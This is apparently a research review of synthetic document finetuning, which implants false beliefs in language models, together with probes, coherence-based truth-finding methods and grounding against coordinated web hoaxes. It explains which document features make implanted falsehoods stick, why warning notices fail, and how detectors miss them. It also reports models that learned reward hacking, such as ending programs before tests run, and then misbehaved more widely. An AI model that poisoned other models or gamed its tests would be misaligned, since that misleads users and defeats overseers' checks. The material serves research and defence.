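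Reasoning lets a model compare what it has learned, but it adds no new observations of an oven. It could still have exposed the inverse-cube law as false, because that law conflicts with much of the physics the model knows. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning had not rewarded models for questioning their own beliefs. They stopped the reasoning at 1,200 tokens because the model had begun to repeat itself, so the result may not hold for newer models that can reason productively for much longer.

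### What probes found

After either SDF or prompting, a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure, so this result alone is weak evidence of belief. The chakras conversation had a similar effect on probes in Gemma without any training.

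The researchers therefore designed a stricter test. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. Because the model had also learned 20 true facts from synthetic documents, the probe could not succeed just by detecting that kind of training.

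The stricter probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every one about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. For these claims, the researchers found no direction in the model's activity that separated the falsehood from real knowledge.

The probe's success on the other claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe of this kind partly responded to signs that a scenario was hypothetical and to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have responded to their style. This emphasis on surprise also affected the models' answers in conversation. When the researchers asked whether a model had any surprising beliefs, it often named the implanted one.

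Implanted claims can also be unusually prominent inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues applied such tools to models trained without the tag or web text, and found traces of the claim even while the models processed unrelated web pages. Ordinary knowledge about cakes does not show up when a model processes text about football, but this difference concerns the claim's prominence, not whether the model treats it as true.

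### What made the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by having Claude revise a poor set, improving one feature at a time. Some of the original documents contradicted the universe context, many referred to the claim only vaguely, and some still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents agree with the universe context, or state its content more directly, strengthened belief substantially. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

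This is the most direct evidence that consistency among documents makes a model more likely to accept a falsehood, but it doesn't separate the effect of consistency from that of repetition. A document that contradicts the universe context also gives the model less text supporting the claim, so the repairs may have worked partly by adding repetitions. A cleaner experiment would state the claim the same number of times in every condition and vary only whether the surrounding details agreed.

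In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these answered direct questions in line with the claim about as often as models trained on varied documents, but they applied it much less in related reasoning. Repetition was enough to teach a model the answer to a question about cake temperatures, but training on documents about ovens, recipes and cookery courses in which the claim was also true helped it apply the claim to maintenance budgets.

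Slocum and colleagues replaced the names in the documents with those of respected real people and institutions, replaced them with believable fictional ones, or removed them, and none of these changes affected belief in the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce belief on some tests. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, had found that source names in a prompt clearly affected which of two conflicting tables a model followed. The results may differ because the synthetic documents all agreed, so the model did not have to choose between a reputable source and a conflicting one.

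The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version specified which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the egregious claims but hardly affected belief in the rest. When asked directly about such documents, the models easily recognized that they were false, but training on them still implanted the claims.

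The warnings probably failed because training rewards a model for predicting the document that follows the notice, and a model does that better if it has stored the claim. 40,000 documents from one generator are no evidence that the claim is true, but the training loss does not give them less weight for sharing a source. The shared source can be visible in the text. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in documents they had generated at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

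One kind of framing completely prevented a model from accepting the claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. When they later asked questions without that instruction, the model answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

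### How much prior knowledge protects a model

The best predictor of success was how probable the claim was to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured this as the probability the original model assigned to the false answers on multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, it explained roughly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

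Plausible claims also needed less training. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, the researchers could repeat a small set of documents many times instead of writing new ones. For one egregious claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

These results partly support Kelly's argument that truths protect one another. A false golf story conflicts with some news reports, while a false law of gravity conflicts with everything the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites. The small models in Krestnikov's experiments lacked such knowledge. But the protection is limited, because the model still used the inverse-cube law in its calculations. In tests on models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones also accepted the false claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.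 Larger models have learned more that conflicts with a false claim, but they also learn more from each new document.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a new belief joins a coherent system, related beliefs should change with it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested this with probes on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The author implanted the claims that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter, that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where one is. For each claim, the test used 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, along with their negations. For instance, a new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 makes it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025.

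The table shows the average probe reading before and after training, where 1 means that the probe classifies a statement as true:

| Model and claim | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, frozen butter | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, location-dependent mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
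| 8B, frozen butter | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, location-dependent mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, readings for related statements rose along with every claim, but readings for unrelated statements also moved, so part of the change may have been general disturbance. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, and related statements clearly rose only with the mathematical claim. The reading for the frozen butter claim rose by 0.38, while the readings for its related statements barely changed.

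The average probe readings for the related statements and for their negations should add up to 1. In the larger model, the sums were between 0.87 and 0.98 before training and between 0.80 and 0.88 afterwards, so by this measure its beliefs became a little less coherent. However, probe readings only roughly approximate probabilities, and each average covers just 20 statements.

The author also concludes that beliefs near 0 or 1 are not resistant to change, because they moved furthest. This doesn't contradict Slocum and colleagues, who measured where beliefs ended up. The larger model's reading for frozen butter moved much further than its reading for the dwarf planet, but the butter reading ended at 0.47 and the dwarf planet reading at 0.94.

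Training on the false claims made plain truths and falsehoods harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average readings shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The author attributes this to the falsehoods, because training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, a larger reduction than the butter documents produced, so the cause may be any large shift in subject.

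Training a model on documents about invented things can also make it more likely to treat other fictional things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents about invented companies and people, then asked about others that the documents never mentioned. The probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. The researchers call this reality drift.

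Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF damages what a finished chat model learned in post-training. They trained the earlier, pretrained version of the model on the documents instead, then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. With this method, the chances for Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation were 25% and 18%, and the intended false beliefs were at least as strong. The tag that Slocum and colleagues used also removes much of the drift, but it makes models show the implanted behaviour less.

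Even without such damage, a model may readily repeat a claim but fail to use it. Højmark and Scheurer found that models could recall implanted information when asked, but that it often did not affect their reasoning or actions in a task. They got better results by writing documents that resembled the task and by leaving out the tag. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a similar failure with documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training changed the attitude a model expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not its behaviour in tasks. Slocum and colleagues saw more transfer, possibly because a program for an oven needs a temperature, and the model could hardly supply one without using what it had learned.

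### One model for any claim in its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger try to avoid this by training a single model to accept whatever claim appears between two markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, and before each document they put the claim it was about between the markers. They also included some documents about true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood. They then gave the model claims it had never seen. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a test question asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

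A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. The same generator wrote the training and test claims, and the rates were lower for false claims from other collections.

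Part of this rise comes from the model no longer citing the prompt as the source of the claim. In a smaller test, the original model followed the claim at a rate of 0.30, but the rate was only 0.08 when counting just the answers that didn't cite the prompt. Citing the source is safer for readers because they can check it, but Sutradhar and Roger needed a model that didn't cite the prompt, since a model that does is not treating the claim as its own knowledge.

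The trained model came close to ordinary SDF on some indirect questions but abandoned its claims more easily when challenged. In the hardest test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references contradicted it. Further training that rewarded the model for using claims without citing them helped somewhat, but the results still fell short of SDF. This training also made the success rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned only not to mention its source.

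Claims about events after the training data ends were a weak point, although they are among the easiest to implant with SDF. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute its statements about them to the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false. They used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model read a false claim and rarely when the trained model did. This suggests that the trained model was not marking the claim as false, but it doesn't show that the model believed the claim, because a model processing a story might not produce those words either.

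### A belief that did not shape later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested implanted beliefs by training the model further and seeing what else it learned. They worked with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent the wider bad behavior, apparently because the model no longer connects cheating with being bad.

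Jose and Stastny tested whether an implanted belief would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents stating that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking positively, maintained this position in debate, and rated its own cheating more favorably.

The researchers next trained the model with the implanted belief on coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. Its runs ended with combined misbehaviour scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs of the original model that learned to cheat. When the instruction said that cheating was acceptable, the original model scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The implanted belief therefore did not protect the model and seems to have increased its misbehaviour.

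A second experiment shows that SDF can affect later learning. Jose and Stastny used it to teach a model to associate reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After the model learned to cheat, it judged moral questions by consequences much more often. They conclude that SDF can create new associations but, at this scale, has trouble overriding those formed in pretraining.

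That explanation fits the evidence, but others do too. An instruction is in front of the model every time it practises cheating, while the model has to recall an implanted belief unprompted, which Højmark and Scheurer found often doesn't happen. The documents may also have reinforced the old link between reward hacking and misbehaviour by discussing it. One opens by recalling how a game-playing program's cheating once seemed like a warning. Jose and Stastny themselves suggest that SDF strengthened this link. They tested only one model and one set of problems. The claim that cheating is acceptable is also partly a value judgment, unlike the facts in the earlier study.

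### Whether the models believe it

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is no easier than checking whether a model believes anything else. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of clear-cut beliefs. If so, each test measures one tendency, and a model can have some of these tendencies without the others.

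By the working definition of belief, models trained with SDF believe many of the more plausible claims. The models repeat these claims, use them in tasks that never mention them, defend them against objections, and in the best cases represent them in a way that the strictest probe could not distinguish from real knowledge. The inverse-cube law fits the definition less well, because the model uses the law in one task and rejects it in another. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards allow belief to come in degrees, which suits these results better than a yes or no.

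The failure in *Shallow Beliefs* rules out using the usual tests of belief depth to predict how a model will respond to further training, but it doesn't show that the model was pretending. A person can sincerely come to think that cheating in a game is harmless and still carry old associations that affect how they develop.

Coherence contributed to these beliefs without making them more likely to be true. When a model defended 450°F, it could give reasons that fitted together because they all came from the same invented description. This is very close to the case that the isolation objection describes, except that the model had also learned ordinary recipes that conflict with 450°F. In these experiments, the model often accepted the false temperature despite those recipes.

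## Methods that use consistency to find truth

A program that compared the model's claims with one another might have flagged the false baking temperature. Several methods use this idea to look for a consistent way to sort claims into true and false. Because different sortings can be equally consistent, each method also needs a way to choose between them.

### Sorting statements by constraints

Paul Thagard's procedure for explanatory coherence sorts statements into an accepted group and a rejected group. In 1998, he and Karsten Verbeurgt gave it a precise form that a computer can use. Two statements that support each other satisfy their constraint if they are in the same group, and two that conflict satisfy theirs if they are in different groups. Each constraint has a weight, and the best division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the largest total weight.

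Suppose there are four statements about the footbridge:

- A: An inspector found corrosion in the supports.
- B: The council has closed the bridge.
- C: The bridge is open.
- D: People walked across the bridge this morning.

A and B support each other, as do C and D, while B conflicts with both C and D. If each of these four constraints has a weight of 1, some of the possible divisions score as follows:

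| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 4 |
| C, D | A, B | 4 |
| A, C, D | B | 3 |
| A, B, C, D | none | 2 |
| A, C | B, D | 1 |

The two best divisions contain the same groups with opposite labels. Swapping the labels never changes the score, because each constraint depends only on whether two statements are in the same group. The calculation can separate two rival accounts of the bridge, but something else has to determine which one is true.

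The credibility Thagard gives to observation reports can break the tie. If accepting D adds an extra point because someone saw people crossing, accepting C and D scores 5 and accepting A and B still scores 4. The outcome then depends on which statements count as observations. If the extra point goes to the forged memo instead, the false account wins 5 to 4. If A and D each get an extra point, three divisions tie at 5.

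A true observation can favor a false conclusion. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) illustrates the method with nine statements about Dutch cities. The most coherent ways to divide these statements put "The Hague is the capital" in the same group as the true statements that parliament meets there and that the prime minister lives there. The capital is Amsterdam, but a group that includes this fact scores slightly lower. Treating the location of parliament as an established fact would therefore lead the program to accept the wrong capital.

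### Language models that build the network

Researchers used to decide by hand which statements support or conflict with each other. Huntsman and Thomas tested whether language models could do this instead, on artificial statements whose relations were known in advance. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". They report promising results for reasoning models.

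Huntsman's *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity* (2025) gives a small example. Bob complains but does it when asked to clean, complains and refuses when asked to fix things, and shops without complaint. Dave behaves much like Bob, and the question is what he will do if someone asks him to fix the WiFi. OpenAI's o1-mini rated how well these four facts and four predictions fitted together. The best division of the statements into two groups put all four facts in the same group, so it was easy to tell which group to accept. This meant rejecting the predictions that Dave would fix the WiFi and that he wouldn't complain.

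In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) applied the method to a real argument, the televised dispute between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. GPT-4o extracted claims from the transcript, o3-mini rated how well they fitted together, and a program scored all 32 ways of splitting the six claims about ending the war into two groups. The highest-scoring split put three claims in favor of diplomacy and an early ceasefire in one group. The other group contained the claims that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken its agreements, that earlier diplomacy had failed because of Russian violations, and that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless.

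Huntsman treated the claim about occupation and broken agreements as an observed fact, which led the method to accept the other two claims in its group and reject the claim that diplomacy is the best way to achieve peace. Yet the diplomacy claim had been rated fairly compatible with the need for guarantees, and a policy-maker could reasonably accept both.

The ratings can also depend on what the model believes is true. In an earlier test, reported in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024), ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave the lowest consistency score to the pair of claims that scientists have conclusively demonstrated evolution and that the Earth is flat. Its explanation was that one was true and the other false, but the two don't contradict each other. GPT-4 avoided this mistake. However, the prompt in Huntsman's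 later paper could cause the same mistake, because it tells the model to ignore whether claims are true but also to give the lowest score to a pair with one true and one false claim. A model that follows the second instruction rates claims partly by what it already believes.

Huntsman proposes "hard-coding" the acceptance of conclusively established statements, so that the accepted group of statements has to agree with known facts. Without such facts, a person has to choose between the groups. Huntsman acknowledges that someone could also hard-code false statements, but argues that lies cannot last when people can easily expose them. That may be true of a public argument with many informed participants, but the forged folder contains no inconsistencies that would expose it.

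### Consistency inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its statements. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels showing which answers are correct.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the model's activity on each. They subtract the average activity for each ending, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is true. Training lowers the average of

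loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving both versions 50% every time, so the second term rewards it for giving one version a probability near zero.

This loss has the same ambiguity as Thagard's constraints. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two values gives the same loss. Training can therefore find a probe that separates true from false answers without showing which side is true. Burns and colleagues compared both readings with the correct answers and reported the more accurate one.

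They also suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle this without labels. Such a statement is true only if both parts are, so swapping "true" and "false" would break this rule. But the same rule holds within a consistent story, so the method could identify what is true in the story without showing that the story matches the world.

In the original tests, over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%. CCS seemed to recover knowledge that the false examples had kept out of the model's answers.

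### Other things that are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the answer to the question. The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them.

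Their experiments showed that CCS often finds a feature other than truth. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and in many runs it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

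In a more realistic test, each prompt included an expert called Alice, whose opinion the researchers also chose at random. The CCS probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. It may not have represented Alice's beliefs at all, because it could have made these predictions by detecting whether the word she used matched the last word of the prompt.

A third test avoided this problem. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it did not give her answer to the final question. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, while remaining accurate on other topics.

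Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. Like Herrmann and Levinstein, they note that other people's beliefs can be consistent too, and representing those beliefs helps a model predict text from the internet. This would help explain why consistency-based probes often failed in Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations.

Consistency may not be the reason CCS worked. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of the original results in which a simpler method was about 97 to 98% as effective. That method ignores consistency and finds the direction in which pairs of answers differ most. If consistency was not the reason, CCS succeeded when truth was the most prominent difference between the answers and failed when something else was.

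*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method for removing distracting features. It groups similar pairs of answers, then subtracts the average activity within each group. This can remove a feature such as "Banana", but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, goes beyond simple consistency. It looks for a set of labels from which a pretrained model can easily predict each label when it sees all the others. The score is

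U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires one claim in each pair to be true, but it doesn't determine which. A model that learned the meaning of "harmless" in earlier training can predict labels more easily when they favor honesty and correct code than when they favor lying and cheating. Swapping every label therefore changes the score.

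ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label that is most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck too early, some that lower it. Without the penalty for contradictions, ICM can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

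Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on these labels and compared them with models trained on supplied labels:

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of mathematical solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

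On the third task, ICM did better than training on the supplied labels, which came from human raters. On the fourth, human annotators got only 60% right, so people could not have provided labels as good as ICM's. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. That assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

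When all the initial labels on the misconception questions were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the method could correct early labels as it went along.

### Where the guidance comes from

ICM's success looks surprising because nobody gives it a correct answer. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain that the guidance comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

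coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each a is the model's answer to one question. Debate between copies of a model maximizes this quantity, and ICM maximizes a close relative of it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, for a model that also learns from some correct labels, favoring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's initial probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces correct answers. For the case without any labels, they offer only a conjecture.

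This account explains why ICM can recover facts that the model's training text mostly states correctly. It also implies that ICM would probably not correct a false belief that fits the rest of what the model has learned. If a model had learned from synthetic documents that cakes bake at 450°F, labels consistent with that temperature might well be the easiest for it to predict.

ICM also fails when nothing leads the model to the concept the researchers want. Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better, without mentioning this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. This failure is harmless in one respect, because nobody would expect the model to predict such an odd preference.

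A more serious problem arises when a different concept is more prominent in the model than the one researchers want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 8B with CCS, similar probes and a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. The stand-in repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM.

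In one test, the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, to a math problem. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. In another test, the prompts were questions about whether statements collected by a fact-checking website were factually correct. Almost every method, including the stand-in for ICM, sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

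The methods also performed poorly when one kind of example was rare. Canavan and colleagues tested how often each method ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one, after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Only one method did so more than 75% of the time, a probe that had learned from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It ranked the sequences correctly 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 67% with the 8B model. A small amount of reliable outside information therefore helped, though not dependably.

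The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments as to mathematics, even though those judgments had no agreed answer. These failures are hard to notice because people would use such methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### Whether models notice contradictions

All these methods assume that a model can tell when statements don't fit together. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but one has earlier said that she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and the other that she doesn't worry about her diet.

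The researchers trained probes to tell the two versions apart from a model's internal activity, either at the end of the critical sentence or at the end of the story. They also asked the model to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7:

| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at end of story | Rating, coherent version | Rating, incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
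| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

The models' activity differed clearly between the stories when they reached the cheeseburger, but most of their ratings hardly differed. The last two models reasoned before answering, and sometimes reported contradictions that were not there. De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not solve the problem, although Qwen3 8B separated the stories much better than the older Qwen2.5 7B.

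The probes may have detected surprise instead of contradiction. In another version, Mary's friend had overheard people talking about a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is still unexpected, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes told this version from the contradictory one only 41 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models were also more sensitive to events that violate common knowledge, such as a rainstorm in the desert, than to people acting out of character. Human reading times showed no clear difference between the two. A model with this weakness could overlook a contradiction between two ordinary-sounding sentences in a forged report. But the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models may do much better.

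### Consistent models and their mistakes

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that the footbridge has corroded, an 80% chance that the council closed it if it has, and a 5% chance that the council closed it if it hasn't. By the law of total probability, those figures imply that the chance of a closure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly for the chance of a closure, at least one of its four figures must be wrong.

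*Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this check to seven frontier models and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Models were more likely to be wrong on questions where they were persistently incoherent. Longer reasoning was not associated with less persistent incoherence. Reasoning did help in Filbry and colleagues' protein task, possibly because the models did not have to infer the possibilities from context.

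Consistency across a model's answers does not guarantee that they are true. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something and then judge it. For instance, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then tried to answer it. In another case, Gemini 2.5 listed the features of a football pitch's six-yard line, then denied that the line had all of them.

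The researchers compared these results with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. In the fitted statistical model, going from chance to perfect agreement roughly tripled the odds of repeating a mistake.

This doesn't mean that making a model more consistent would make it less accurate. The pattern appeared only in comparisons between models, and there were just ten. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made about it. The association also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score well on many of the tests and also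 miss mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency.

Some tools look for false answers by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. This can catch guesses, which tend to vary, but it would not catch a falsehood that the model has learned well. A model trained to believe the false temperature of 450°F, for example, may give it every time. Asking a different model is a better check only if that model makes different errors, and Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research showing that leading models often make the same ones.

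## What kinds of grounding could resist a consistent falsehood

Comparing a model's answers with one another, or with another model's answers, can't expose an error that they all share. To correct such an error, a model needs some form of grounding.

Suppose a competitor wants to damage a company that makes kitchen scales. The competitor sends out a press release in the company's name, falsely announcing a recall of its best-selling scale because the scale reads 5% too high. Ten websites carry the story. Some copy the release, others reword it, and none contradicts it. A week later, someone who owns the scale asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot's training ended months ago, so it searches the web and finds the ten pages.

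The ten pages all derive from one release, so they should count as a single report. If such a report is twice as likely to appear after a real recall as without one, it raises a 1% probability of a recall to 2%. Ten independent reports of the same strength would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability from 1% to 91%.

A single page may be enough for a hoax. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then repeated as true. According to Futurism, the post praised the journalist's skill at eating hot dogs, and the chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false claims.

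### Relying more on stored knowledge

One remedy is to make a model rely more on what it learned in training than on what it reads. Li and colleagues developed a method for this, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), that needs no further training. They first look for a few attention heads where scaling the output up or down makes the learned answer more probable with every kind of misleading text they try. JuICE then runs the model on the prompt twice, saving the output of those heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of it in the second.

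JuICE needs two runs because simpler interventions can cancel each other out. After Gemma 2B read a coherent false paragraph about a capital city, switching off the component whose removal helped most raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 12%. Switching off the top three such components raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. Li and colleagues report that JuICE can almost completely reverse a model's tendency to follow such paragraphs. They tested it on small models and on lasting facts, such as official languages and the founders of companies.

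For the invented recall, the model has no stored answer that JuICE could restore. It could still reject any event it had not learned about in training. In the experiments by Metales and colleagues, models accepted at most 1% of false claims about invented people when they saw no report. A chatbot that ignored the ten pages would therefore probably not repeat the falsehood, but it would also miss every real recall since its training ended, and so would not warn the owner of a faulty scale.

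JuICE can also steer a model towards its documents instead of its memory. The method doesn't determine which is right, so someone has to decide in advance which to trust.

### Questioning premises and recognizing fiction

Developers could instead train a model to check a question's premises. Such training reduced errors in *BrokenMath*, where a model could catch a false premise by reasoning. But a model can check the premise of "Why did the company recall this scale?" only by looking for evidence of the recall. A well-trained model would do so and find ten pages that repeat the false claim.

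Letting the model withhold judgment may help. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, the small model phi4 gave it for 68% of false claims about invented people after one report, but for only 4% after three identical copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 89% to 41%. After three differently worded reports, Gemini accepted every claim. The models were given this option in a prompt rather than trained to use it, but the results suggest that ten pages would overcome a good deal of caution.

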